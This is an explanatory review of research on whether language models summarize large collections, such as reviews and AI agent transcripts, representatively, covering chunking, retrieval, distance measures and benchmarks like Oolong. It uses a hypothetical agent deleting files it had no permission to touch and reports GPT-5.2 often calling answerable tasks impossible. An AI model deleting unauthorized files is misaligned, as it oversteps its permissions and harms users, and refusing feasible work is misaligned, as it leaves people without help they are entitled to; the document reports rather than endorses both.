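# Do language models summarize large collections of text representatively, or fix on salient examples?

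## What a representative summary is and how to measure one

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can summarize a very large collection of text in a page. People use them to summarize product reviews, public comments, chat logs and transcripts (full records of an AI system's messages, reasoning and actions during a task). People who request these summaries usually don't plan to read the collection, so they can easily miss that a summary is misleading.

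The prevalence of a property is the share of items in a collection, such as reviews, comments or transcripts, that have it. A summary is representative, or distributionally faithful, when the prevalences it conveys match the real ones. For example, a collection might contain 1,000 transcripts of an AI agent at work. In 800 of them nothing notable happens, in 180 the agent makes a minor error, and in 20 there is a serious incident, such as the agent deleting files it had no permission to touch. A reader of a representative summary should conclude that serious incidents happen in about 2% of runs.

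### How a model receives a collection

A model can only take in so much text at once. *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) calls this limit the context window and measures it in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. If all 1,000 transcripts fit, the simplest method is to paste them in and ask.

When the input contains the whole collection, any errors arise inside the model. In *OOLONG*, Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) tested models on questions about a whole collection, which are harder than looking something up. To find one fact, a model needs only a small part of the text and can ignore the rest. To describe a collection, it has to find the relevant items, judge each one, and combine the judgements into a statement about the whole, a step called aggregation. They found that the bottleneck was finding the items and combining the judgements,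 not judging each item. A model that would label any single transcript correctly may therefore still get the proportions wrong for a thousand. An item's position in the input can also matter. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) reports that researchers have found strong position biases in how models use long context windows, which had seemed to remove most of the need to split texts up.

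When a collection doesn't fit in a model's context window, software cuts it into chunks. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, describe the common method, hierarchical merging, in which the model summarizes each chunk separately and then merges the summaries, in several rounds if necessary. In a variant from *BookAsSumQA* (2025), the model updates and compresses one running summary with each new chunk. Both methods lose information. If a fact is split across two chunks, the model never processes all of it at once. *Automated Summarization of Financial News Using Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports this problem in a 2023 experiment with financial news. Ou and Lapata add that repeated merging can amplify a model's fabrications.

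Summarizing in chunks and then merging the summaries can also make rare events look either too common or too rare, depending on the prompt and the model's tendencies. Suppose the 1,000 transcripts are split into 20 chunks of 50. If the 20 serious incidents fall at random, about 13 of the chunks will contain at least one. If the model mentions a serious incident whenever a chunk has one, 13 of the 20 summaries passed to the merging step will include one, and something that happened in 2% of the transcripts will look typical. If the model instead leaves out anything that happened only once in a chunk, most of those mentions will disappear in the first round, and later rounds can't recover them. Passing counts along with the summaries would help, but the basic method doesn't require it.

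Some systems discard partial results by design. GraphRAG, built by Edge and colleagues, groups related people, places and events from the texts. A model summarizes each group, then writes a partial answer to the user's question from each batch of summaries and scores that answer from 0 to 100 for helpfulness. GraphRAG discards answers that score zero and adds the rest to the final prompt, highest score first, until the prompt is full. This step doesn't account for how many items each answer is based on, so a higher-scoring answer based on a few items can displace a lower-scoring one based on many.

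The remaining option is to show the model only a sample. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then gives the model the few texts whose embeddings are closest to that of the user's question. This works well when a few texts contain the answer. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) gives "What are the main themes in the dataset?" as an example of a question RAG handles badly, because a text's closeness to the question doesn't show how typical the text is. If a user asks what went wrong in the 1,000 runs, the 20 nearest transcripts may well all be failures.

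*WARP* (Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which 60% of a hotel's reviewers are satisfied and 40% complain about noise. Similarity scoring favours the dominant cluster, so the retrieved reviews over-represent the satisfied guests. Retrieving for variety may not fix this either. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2026) points out that two texts with opposite verdicts on the same topic may use similar words and have similar embeddings, in which case a method that penalizes near-duplicates would drop one of them. The paper also cites a test in which current retrievers returned every perspective on a question only 40% of the time.

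Sampling can be done fairly. The method in *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) goes through opinions in order of relevance and adds each one only if the sample's mix of sentiments, topics and emotions stays within targets set by the whole collection. But even a fair sample often misses rare items if it is small. A random draw of 20 from the 1,000 transcripts contains no serious incident about two-thirds of the time.

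*SPD-RAG* (2026) combines these approaches. A separate agent searches each document, and a model then merges the findings in rounds, which brings back the risks of merging. Bertsch and colleagues mention that, instead of asking the model for proportions, users could have it label every item separately and count the labels with ordinary code. They doubt that many users do this, since most people upload a large file and ask their question.

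### Stated prevalence, emphasis and impression

The plainest mistake in a summary is a wrong number, such as "about a third of the runs had a serious incident" when far fewer did. Words like "most", "some" and "a few" state prevalence more loosely and can be wrong in the same way. Emphasis is the weight a summary gives to a property through space, order of mention or strength of wording, and it can be lopsided even when every figure is correct. The impression is what a reader ends up believing about the collection.

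Agrawal and colleagues make this distinction mathematically, using separate symbols for the distribution of opinion in the population, in the retrieved texts, and as a reader infers it from the answer. The last matters most and is the hardest to measure. In their experiments, five annotators chose between pairs of answers, which isn't quite the same as asking people what shares they had inferred.

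All three can differ within one summary. A summary may open with the correct figure of 2% and then spend four paragraphs on the incidents. Or it may give no figure and say only "Agents delete files without permission." Linguists call a sentence like this a generic, and people may accept a generic even when few members of the group have the trait. *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences* (Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz, 2024) discusses the standard example, "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", which people commonly accept although only about 1% of mosquitoes do. In the paper's survey of 199 people, everyone accepted "Birds fly" and "Dogs bark", while acceptance of generics about a dangerous but uncommon trait ranged from 47% to 96%. In an experiment with invented facts about animals, people were more likely to call a generic true if the trait was dangerous. The effect was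 about as large as that of raising the trait's prevalence by almost ten percentage points.

So a model can write that agents delete files, and many readers will agree that this is true of a collection in which only 2% did. The sentence contains no information about how often it happened, and it isn't obvious what frequency readers will infer. Mirabile and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who had read a generic assigned a *lower* probability to striking traits than to ordinary ones, perhaps because readers discount alarming generalities a little. Measuring the impression a summary leaves therefore requires asking readers.

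The usual tests of whether a summary is faithful don't detect any of this, because they check one sentence at a time. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), the evaluating model gets the source and one sentence of the summary, and decides whether the source supports every factual claim in that sentence. Under the guidelines in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), a sentence is factually consistent even if it omits some or all of the specific details. These rules are sensible for catching fabrication, but a summary of a collection can pass them with almost any selection of the contents. Every claim in the summary of the noisy hotel can trace back to a real review, as Thakur and colleagues observe, while the reader never learns that two guests in five had a bad time. A summary made up of forty accurate sentences about the 20 incidents would also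 pass.

Few standard benchmarks could have exposed the gap. Agrawal and colleagues reviewed 36 benchmarks for retrieval systems and found only one that dealt with combining opinions. A better standard comes from a related problem, how to summarize the range of answers a model might give to a question. *SelfReflect* (2025) defines the ideal summary as one that omits nothing important from that range, adds nothing to it, and keeps the relative likelihoods of the answers. Sentence-level checks can catch additions but don't test whether the summary keeps those likelihoods.

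### Total variation distance

To put a number on the mismatch, sort the items into categories. Write p for the true share of a category and q for the share that the summary conveys. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σ |p − q|

Total variation distance runs from 0, when the shares agree exactly, to 1, when the two distributions have no category in common. It is a standard tool in probability theory, and researchers also use it to compare the outputs of language models, as in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026).

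Suppose a model summarizes the 1,000 transcripts and splits its text 30/30/40 between uneventful runs, minor errors and serious incidents.

| Category | True share (p) | Share of text (q) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneventful | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Minor errors | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Serious incidents | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The differences add up to 1.00, and half of that is 0.50. This means that half of the summary's text would have to move to another category for its proportions to match the collection's. Minor errors get 12 percentage points too much of the text and serious incidents get 38 too much, so uneventful runs get 50 too little.

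That summary isn't necessarily bad. Here q is share of text, so the 0.50 measures only emphasis. Whoever deals with a deleted file needs to know which file it was, when it was deleted, and what the agent had been told. Eight hundred uneventful runs need only one sentence. A strictly proportional summary would give the incidents 2% of its words, or six words on a 300-word page, and would be useless to the people responsible for the agent. The case is less clear for opinions, and researchers disagree about how much space a minority view deserves.

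The same formula measures the error in stated prevalence if q is the percentages stated in the text, and the error in readers' impressions if q is their estimates. If the summary above also contains the sentence "serious incidents occurred in 20 of 1,000 runs", the prevalence it states is exactly right, at 2%. If readers then guess 3%, the heavy emphasis has done no harm, but if they guess 30%, the summary has misled them even though every word was true. Giving space to a rare event signals that it matters, but readers can misjudge how common the event is when that space is their only clue.

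A second model can be a cheaper substitute for human readers. In *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023) start from the idea that a summary should convey a weighted average of its inputs, so that a digest of film reviews reflects the average critic. They used a separate model to measure the sentiment of each digest. On digests written by people, its measurements correlated at 0.84 with the films' actual scores, which is good but leaves some measurement error. An average also hides disagreement, because a film that half the critics love and half hate can get the same mean as one that leaves everybody lukewarm. And p is rarely known directly, since it usually comes from labels, which contain mistakes that a careful count has to correct for.

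Total variation distance can be low even when a summary omits a rare but important category. A summary that leaves out the serious incidents and splits its text 82/18/0 has a distance of 0.02, which is close to perfect, but it is probably the worst summary for anyone responsible for the agent.

A summary can therefore make two opposite errors, and one number can't measure both. It can drop a rare property, by omitting it or shrinking it well below its real share, or inflate it, by making it seem more common than it is. The distance can increase a lot when a property is inflated but changes little when one is dropped, because a 2% share can rise by up to 98 percentage points but fall by only 2. The distance also has no sign, so it doesn't show which error occurred. It helps to check each category's ratio of q to p as well, which for serious incidents is 20 in the 30/30/40 summary and 0 in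 the one that omits them. One summary can make both errors, inflating a lurid type of incident while dropping a dull one that is equally common. The two errors can also cancel out in an average over many summaries.

Total variation distance also ignores the order of the categories. A summary with a 30/68/2 split, which overstates minor errors but gets the share of serious incidents right, is also at distance 0.50. Most people would call that a milder distortion than 30/30/40. Thakur and colleagues prefer the Wasserstein distance for this reason, because it takes into account how far the weight has to move as well as how much. Counting one step between neighbouring categories, 30/68/2 scores 0.50 and 30/30/40 scores 0.88. The drawback is that someone has to decide how large the steps are, such as whether a serious incident is two steps from an uneventful run or ten. Where categories have no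 natural order, such as the topics of complaints, total variation distance is the simpler choice.

### Position, salience and the availability heuristic

One possible reason a summary departs from the true shares is the position of items in the input. A position effect is a change in an item's influence that comes only from where it appears. It is called primacy if early items gain influence and recency if late ones do. Edge and colleagues, for instance, chose their chunk size knowing that a model recalls less of the early text in longer chunks.

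The other suspected cause is salience, meaning whatever makes an item stand out: vividness, severity, oddity, or position again. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) tested what 13 models treat as important by reducing the word limit for summaries from 200 to 10 and checking what dropped out first. The models were consistent, and how often a topic came up across documents did not predict how well it survived the shorter limits. For example, adverse effects came up in only 26% of the abstracts of medical trials but kept a steady place in the summaries of those abstracts. The models' own ratings of each topic's importance did not match what they kept in their summaries, so asking a model whether its summary is fair is a poor check. Each summary covered a single document, however, so the study does not show whether models overstate rare items when they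 summarize a collection.

The worry that language models fix on salient examples comes from research on people. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which they called the availability heuristic. In one study, they played people a recording of 39 names, 19 of them famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Listeners asked to recall the names remembered an average of 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the others. Of 99 other listeners asked whether the list held more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. According to Read the Sequences' *Availability*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues found a similar bias in judgements about causes of death in 1978, with people thinking homicide was more frequent than suicide when suicide was twice as frequent.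 Tversky and Kahneman thought the heuristic mostly works, because frequent things are usually easier to recall, but fails when something other than frequency, such as fame, makes an example memorable.

This result does not show what language models do, even though they learned from human writing. The listeners had to rely on memory, whereas a model with the whole collection in its context window still has every item available when it writes. (Hierarchical merging is closer to the listeners' position, since only the summaries are left by the last round.) Models also make different errors from people on the psychologists' own questions. Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026), in *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, asked 169 people and three models from 2024 and 2025 whether R is more often the first or the third letter of a word. In English, 24% of people gave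 the correct answer, the third, compared with 59% for GPT-4o, 72% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 95% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When asked whether "yes" or "no" is the more common word, GPT-4o was right 3.5% of the time in English and 84.5% in Hebrew, which doesn't look much like the result of a single human-style shortcut. These questions also test what a model has learned about language in general, not how it treats a set of transcripts it has just been given. To test that, researchers need a collection whose true shares are already known.

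## Tests with countable answers

Bertsch and colleagues built the Oolong benchmark from such collections. For its first half, Oolong-synth, they took ten datasets of labeled short texts, such as text messages marked as spam or not spam, news stories sorted by topic, and app reviews marked positive or negative. They put texts from one dataset into a single input, left out the labels, and asked models how the labels were distributed.

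Each input has its own randomly drawn label shares, so spam might make up 15% of the messages in one input and 70% in the next. Knowing that most text messages aren't spam therefore doesn't help a model. Each text also has an assigned date and user ID. Some questions ask which label is most common in the whole input, whether one label is more common than another, or how many texts have a given label. Others cover only certain users, or ask about change over time, such as whether a label was more common before a given date than after it. There are 400 test questions at each input length.

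The second half, Oolong-real, consists of transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show whose cast plays Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours an episode. Fans have recorded the dice rolls and spells by hand, and their statistics provide the answers to questions such as how many spells a character cast or what percentage of rolls came up 20. An episode averages 55,000 tokens, and the longest inputs join 24 episodes. The players go off on tangents, return to earlier events and sometimes revise them, so it is hard to split the transcript into separate items and count them. Because the fans' statistics are public, models might have memorized them. To check, Bertsch and colleagues asked three models 100 of the questions without the transcripts, three times each, and the best run got six right.

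Most answers are simply right or wrong, but a count can earn partial credit. If y is the true count and ŷ is the model's count, then

score = 0.75^|y − ŷ|

An exact count scores 1, a count that is off by one scores 0.75, and a count that is off by 5 scores 0.75⁵, or about 0.24. The score doesn't depend on the total, so a model that counts 15 instead of 20 gets the same 0.24 as one that counts 1,005 instead of 1,000.

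This scoring rule is harsh if the goal is to measure prevalence. An input of 128,000 tokens holds about 2,500 app reviews. If 500 of them are negative and the model counts 525, it has estimated the share at 21% instead of 20%. That would be excellent in a summary, but it scores less than 0.001. A model can therefore score low on a counting question and still describe the collection fairly accurately. Questions about which label is more common are a better guide, although a handful of texts can decide the answer when two labels are nearly tied.

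### Results on Oolong

Scores fell steeply as inputs got longer. These are the percentages for five of the models on Oolong-synth:

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.9 | 12.9 | 11.9 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the only model Bertsch and colleagues tested that scored above 50% at 128,000 tokens. Scores on the game transcripts declined similarly. When the input grew from one episode to three, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 64.7% to 54.1% and GPT-5's fell from 58.7% to 36.5%.

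Longer inputs might be harder because labelling mistakes pile up, or because more labels are harder to combine. To find out which, the researchers wrote the correct label next to every text and tested four models again. Scores rose by only 0.79 to 10.9 points, depending on the model, and the gain wasn't consistently larger for longer inputs. This is the main evidence that labelling each text isn't the bottleneck. In a similar test with the transcripts, they gave models a list of which spells belong to which level and what each type of roll is for, which raised GPT-5's score by 3.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 2.6.

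However, the labels were easy by design. Bertsch and colleagues chose tasks that people find simple and discarded the texts that two weaker models both mislabelled (under 1% of each dataset). Labelling mistakes would probably matter more with harder judgements, such as whether a comment is sarcastic or whether an agent's action was an error. Even on Oolong, *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), which divided the inputs among several agents, found that labelling and merging mistakes both compounded as inputs grew.

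Bertsch and colleagues also had GPT-5 search the transcripts instead of reading them. It had a keyword search tool and could run code, with up to five steps to answer each question about one or two episodes. It scored 16 to 18 points lower than when it read the transcripts. Search can work well for finding one spell, but counting spells requires finding all of them.

### Refusals and unfinished answers

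Models lost some points by not answering questions. GPT-5.2 did much worse than the older GPT-5, mainly because it often called the task impossible or intractable. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right, while GPT-5.2 attempted 32% and got 52.8% of those right. Overall, GPT-5 answered about 37% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.2 about 17%. GPT-5.2 may have been more accurate on the questions it attempted only because it attempted easier ones.

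On Oolong-synth, some reasoning models reached their maximum output length while still writing out the intermediate steps that come before an answer. DeepSeek-R1 typically began labelling each text and never finished. In a sample of 2,400 of its reasoning traces, 56.3% contained no answer, and 26.6% contained discussion of whether the task was feasible. This is why it scored below random guessing on Oolong-synth, although it beat o4-mini on the game transcripts. On inputs of 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the maximum on 64% of questions and Gemini 3 Pro on 45%. More reasoning didn't reliably help the models that did finish. GPT-5-nano scored better at high reasoning effort than at low only on inputs of up to about 64,000 tokens.

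Oolong gives a zero to both missing and wrong answers, so GPT-5's 46.4% at 128,000 tokens doesn't mean that it would misinform its user the rest of the time. A missing answer does much less harm than a wrong one to someone who wants to know what is in a collection, because they can see that it is missing. But a model writing a summary can avoid counting without refusing, by writing "many users" or "some runs", and then the reader has no sign that anything went wrong.

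### Newer models

Most of these models date from 2025, and there has been some progress since. In September 2026, *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol on 50 questions from Oolong-synth at 128,000 tokens. The model got 64% right when it read the input directly. That is about level with Gemini 3 Pro, but the margin of error with 50 questions is about 13 points either way, and the two scores may treat partial credit differently.

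The same model did better with tools. Pham and colleagues tried four systems that let it search the input, run code on it or pass pieces of it to further model calls, and accuracy ranged from 70% to 86%. The most accurate system, which gave the model access to files and a command line, was also the cheapest, at $0.22 per question compared with $0.69 for direct reading. GPT-5 did worse with its search tool, possibly because the game transcripts are continuous talk, whereas Oolong-synth consists of separate short texts that a program can go through one at a time.

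OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.6-sol. They may well score higher, though GPT-5.2's drop is a reason not to assume so. In October 2026, *Trained Agentic Context Management* still described Oolong-synth as unsaturated by frontier models. A leading model of 2026 that simply read a long input got roughly a third of the questions wrong, and it avoided many of those errors when it could split up the work or count in code.

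### Estimating shares instead of counting

The earlier task most similar to Oolong is in *ZeroSCROLLS* (2023), where a model reads 50 hotel reviews and outputs the percentage that are positive. *ZeroSCROLLS* leaves out three-star reviews to keep the answer clear. In a shorter version with ten reviews at a time, five people read 500 reviews between them, misjudged 8, and made no mistakes in adding up.

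Other tests are based on database queries. *SciTrek* (2025) tests models on counting, sorting and comparing the titles, authors and references in a set of scientific articles. Its questions are generated from database queries, so each has a definite right answer. HoloBench, an earlier benchmark, adapts existing collections of database questions in much the same way. Both are clean tests of arithmetic over long texts, but they are less relevant to reviews or transcripts, where the hard part may be deciding what an item says.

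*Beyond Facts* (Guo, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to what the reader of a summary needs. The researchers gave models 50 YouTube comments about a film or song and asked what percentage were positive, or what percentage dealt with topics such as the acting or the plot. Three models had labelled the comments by majority vote, and human checkers agreed with 95% of the labels. The score is based on total variation distance.

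GPT-5.1 did best, with an average distance of 0.07 on simple shares and 0.15 on combinations, such as the share of comments that praise the acting. Splitting the comments evenly between the categories would have given 0.35 and 0.52. So a good model given 50 comments gets the shares roughly right. GPT-5.1 was less reliable at ranking the categories. It named the most common sentiment or topic correctly 86% of the time, but the second most common combination only 56% of the time. All the models tended to do better when one category clearly dominated, which is also when a user would most easily notice a mistake.

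It may seem odd that models can be decent at shares and bad at counts. Part of the explanation is that a count has many chances to go wrong. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, asked models to count records scattered through a longer text. Without reasoning, the median accuracy across 12 groups of models fell from 100% with 3 records to 30% with 10 and 0% with 20, even in short passages. Reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 points on average, because the model could list the records one after another. But each step can still fail. If the chance of failure at each step is γ, the chance of a perfect count of N records is about

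(1 − γ)^N

If a model has a 1% chance of failing on each record (γ = 1%), it would count 20 records correctly 82% of the time and 500 records correctly less than 1% of the time. But if each failure is a missed record, it would still find 495 of the 500 on average, so almost every share it calculated would be close to correct.

This result offers some reassurance about common properties but very little about rare ones. Leaving the serious incidents out of the 1,000 transcripts adds only 0.02 to the distance, well below GPT-5.1's 0.07. And with 50 comments, a property found in 2% of them appears only once, so this test provides little evidence about rare properties either way.

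The good scores also call for caution because models can partly guess the answers from background information. When Guo and colleagues withheld the comments and gave models only background such as the title, cast and synopsis, every model still beat the even split, even though the films and songs were newer than its training data. Scores improved when the comments were included, so the models did use them. But a model that relies partly on its expectations will presumably do worst when the comments contradict them, as when viewers hated a film despite its celebrated cast. Summaries are most useful for such collections. Background information can't help with Oolong's questions because its shares are random, which may be one reason they are harder.

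### Counts that are too high or too low

Like total variation distance, Oolong's scoring rule ignores whether an estimate is too high or too low, so these tests show that models miscount but not whether they drop rare properties or inflate them. The labels, which cover spam, news topics and dice rolls, also don't differ much in how alarming they are, so a model could do well on all of these tests and still fixate on a single transcript in which an agent deleted a database.

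Some other studies record the direction of errors. Of these, *The Rarity Blind Spot* (Maekawa, Iso and Bhutani, 2025) tests the task closest to summarizing a collection. It gave models sets of 10 to 40 résumés or news summaries, controlled how many documents contained each feature, and asked the models to pick out the rare features. In the hardest setting, a feature was rare if it appeared in at most 8 of 40 documents. Of the features that Gemini 2.5 Flash listed as rare, 22% were rare and 76% were common. (The paper's text calls the 76% a share of errors, but the total in its table includes correct answers.) In a summary, this mistake would present a typical trait as a distinguishing one, for example by praising a candidate for experience that most applicants have.

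Maekawa and colleagues compare this to base-rate neglect, the human tendency to ignore how common something is in favour of more striking information. The evidence for this comparison is suggestive at best. Each set of 40 documents contained only about 20 rare features, thinly spread, so a model that picked features at random would also have listed mostly common ones. A feature in 9 documents also counted as common, so some of the errors may have been only slightly wrong. The result does show that even the best of the ten models they tested was poor at judging how common features were.

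On simpler tasks, whether wrong counts are too low or too high depends on the model. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven open-weight models to count the items in lists of 3 to 15. On lists of common English words, Llama 3.1 70B's wrong answers were too low 99% of the time, while Qwen 2.5 72B's were too low only 11% of the time. Some models also favoured particular numbers. Qwen 2.5 32B was always right about lists of ten but right only 5% of the time about lists of eleven, because it tended to give a nearby even number. A simple statistical model trained on the models' internal activations recovered the true count for 85% to 96% of wrong answers, which suggests that much of the error arises late, when the model turns its count into an answer. The models are older and the lists very short, but the results show that language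 models do not all tend to undercount.

The wording of a question can also push a count up. In an example from *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), GPT-4o found one language error in a passage when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt suggested that there were six, it reported six, but the other five were trivial or not errors. In another example, Gemini 2.5 Flash reported two errors when the prompt suggested five, though the passage contained more than two. Each example is a single passage, and a user who asks what went wrong in 1,000 transcripts usually doesn't suggest a number. But the question still implies that something went wrong, and a model may pad its answer with trivial problems.

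There is also a reason to expect rare things to come out too high and common things too low. In a test of counting objects in images, *What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* (2026) found that models overcounted by about one object on average when there were none, and undercounted once there were four or more. Some of this is unavoidable, because a count of zero can only be wrong in one direction. Images aren't text, but the same logic applies to a model that labels texts one at a time. Suppose it correctly recognizes a fraction r of the items that have a property, and wrongly flags a fraction f of those that don't. If the true prevalence is p, the measured prevalence is

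q = rp + f(1 − p)

When few items have a property, even a tiny false-positive rate produces many false alarms relative to the real cases, because nearly all the items can be wrongly flagged. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a model that catches 90% of it and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will overstate the prevalence by about 90%.

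If the model catches 90% of the items in every category of the 1,000 transcripts and wrongly adds 1% of the others, it will report about 28 serious incidents instead of 20, and 722 uneventful runs instead of 800. At these error rates, it overcounts any property with a prevalence below about 9% and undercounts any property above that. Readers can correct the counts if they know both error rates, but not from the summary alone.

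This calculation only covers labelling, though, and the Oolong results suggest that a model reading a whole collection at once goes wrong mostly at later steps, where it could just as easily miss the 20 incidents altogether. None of these studies measures whether models overcount or undercount rare categories in a large collection of text, but the data to do so may already exist. Bertsch and colleagues released their models' outputs wherever they could, and many of the questions are about how many texts have a given label. Subtracting the true count from each answer, and sorting the results by how common the label was, would show whether those models overcounted or undercounted rare labels.

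## Summaries of reviews and studies checked against known results

In counting tests, models give a number, but most users ask for a summary. To check whether a prose summary matches its collection, researchers need collections whose overall result is already known. DeYoung and colleagues used collections of film reviews and medical trials in their 2023 study.

The film data come from Rotten Tomatoes, a website that publishes the share of critics who liked each film and a short staff-written summary of what they thought. The dataset has 9,095 films and 244,000 reviews, or about 27 short reviews per film. The medical data are about 2,600 systematic reviews from Cochrane, an international non-profit. Each review gathers the trials of a treatment and pools their results into an overall estimate of its effect. Together the reviews cover 16,500 trials.

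In both cases the right answer is roughly a weighted mean of the inputs:

z = (1/n) Σ αⱼzⱼ

Here n is the number of inputs, zⱼ is the verdict of input j, and αⱼ is its weight. For films, every weight is 1, and zⱼ is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, so z is the share of positive reviews. A film with 15 positive reviews out of 20 has a target of 0.75. For trials, a common method makes each weight proportional to the inverse of the trial's variance, so one large, precise trial can outweigh several small ones. A model that only counted the trials in favour of a treatment could therefore reach the wrong conclusion even if its count was correct.

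A separate, smaller language model, trained on snippets of film reviews, then scored the sentiment of each summary. The correlation between these scores and the films' real scores was 0.90 for GPT-4's summaries and 0.84 for those by Rotten Tomatoes staff. For the 14 other systems, all weaker and mostly older, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.79.

GPT-4's summaries averaged 133 tokens and the staff's averaged 31, so GPT-4 had more room for nuance and the scoring model had more text to base its scores on. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that GPT-4 summarized critics better than people did. The prompt also mattered. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4 to summarize the reviews, it summarized them one by one. It gave an overall verdict once they added an example and asked for an "opinionated summary" in its own words.

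A correlation also can't show whether the summaries were too favorable or too unfavorable. It could be perfect even if every summary made its film sound 20 points better than it was. And the share of critics who liked a film doesn't measure how much they liked it. A film that every critic found mildly pleasant scores 100%, although an accurate summary of its reviews would sound lukewarm.

The medical results are much harder to interpret. A program called RobotReviewer classified each summary by whether it reported a statistically significant effect, and the researchers compared this with the pooled result. The two matched for only 68.6% of the summaries written by Cochrane's own experts. Only about a third of the reviews had found a significant effect, so a program that labeled every summary "not significant" would have done about as well. The match rate for GPT-4's summaries was 64.0%. GPT-4's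 summaries scored higher than the experts' (0.63 against 0.58) on a measure that gives both labels equal weight, but DeYoung and colleagues thought this might be because GPT-4 opened with clear, formulaic statements about whether the treatment worked. A program can classify such statements more easily, whether or not they are right.

### Changing the order and the mix

Because a good score on the original collections could have several causes, DeYoung and colleagues also shuffled each film's reviews 100 times and had the models summarize every version. The order of the reviews doesn't change what the critics thought, but the sentiment of most models' summaries varied considerably. In the medical data, some summaries switched between reporting a significant effect and reporting none. GPT-4's summaries varied less than most, although to save money the researchers gave it only ten shuffles of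 100 inputs. This test doesn't show which positions in the input influence the summary most, but later experiments examine that.

For films with mixed reviews, they also deleted 10% of the positive reviews, then 20%, and so on until none were left, while keeping all the negative ones. Then they did the reverse. If a film has ten reviews of each kind, deleting five positive ones lowers the positive share from 50% to 33%, and the summary should become less favourable. Across films, the sentiment of human-written summaries changed about one for one with the share of positive reviews. The models' summaries tended to be either favourable or unfavourable, and only a large change in the reviews moved them from one to the other.

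| Summaries by | Correlation, all reviews | Correlation, changed mix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| QT (copies representative sentences) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| PRIMERA | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| AceSum | 0.44 | 0.42 |

This error is closer to dropping than to inflating. If a summary sounds equally favourable whether 20% or 40% of critics disliked a film, readers can't tell how large the dissenting group was. Losing a 2% category is a somewhat different problem, which an overall sentiment score can't detect.

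GPT-4 fell from first place to below several much weaker systems. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that models may have memorized some of the original summaries, or that removing strongly worded reviews may have made the task harder. GPT-4's prompt also named the film, so the model could have drawn on information about the film's reception from its training data. For a famous success, that information would still be positive after half of the good reviews were deleted from the input. Whichever explanation is right, the 0.90 probably overstates how well GPT-4 would have summarized reviews of something absent from its training data.

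In the medical version, the researchers took 139 reviews with conflicting trials and removed enough trials from each to reverse its pooled result. GPT-4's summaries then matched the new result 53% of the time. The measuring program was so weak that this figure could reflect poor summaries, poor measurement or both.

### Newer tests

Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) returned to the Rotten Tomatoes data with GPT-5 and some smaller models in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*. They had GPT-4.1 rate how accurately each summary conveyed the relative prevalence of opinions, on a scale from 1 to 10. When prompted to fuse all the reviews into one summary, GPT-5 scored 6.8, about the same as the far smaller Qwen3-4B, while Llama 3.2 3B scored 1.3. The researchers also read the summaries of 50 films themselves and found that GPT-5 distinguished majority from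 minority views most systematically, while the Llama models often obscured disagreement.

This is only a partial repeat because the study doesn't compare the summaries with the films' actual scores. GPT-4.1 must estimate how common each opinion is to rate a summary's prevalence, and that is the skill in doubt. So a score of 6.8 can't be converted into a correlation or an error in percentage points.

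In a more recent study of medical reviews, *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) avoided the measurement problem by asking multiple-choice questions. They gave 24 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews and asked, for example, whether one treatment prevented more strokes than another. The best model, DeepSeek V3, agreed with the review 62% of the time, and GPT-4.1 agreed 60% of the time.

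Accuracy depended heavily on whether the individual studies agreed with the review. DeepSeek V3 got 92% of questions right when every study on its own pointed to the review's answer, and 41% when none did. Polzak and colleagues take this as a sign that models don't question weak evidence as experts do. But part of the gap may come from the method. They measured agreement by having DeepSeek V3 answer each question from one study at a time, so any study it misread counted as disagreeing. Several small trials can also each be inconclusive and still show a clear effect when pooled. A summary that faithfully reported what most of those trials found would then be wrong about the treatment.

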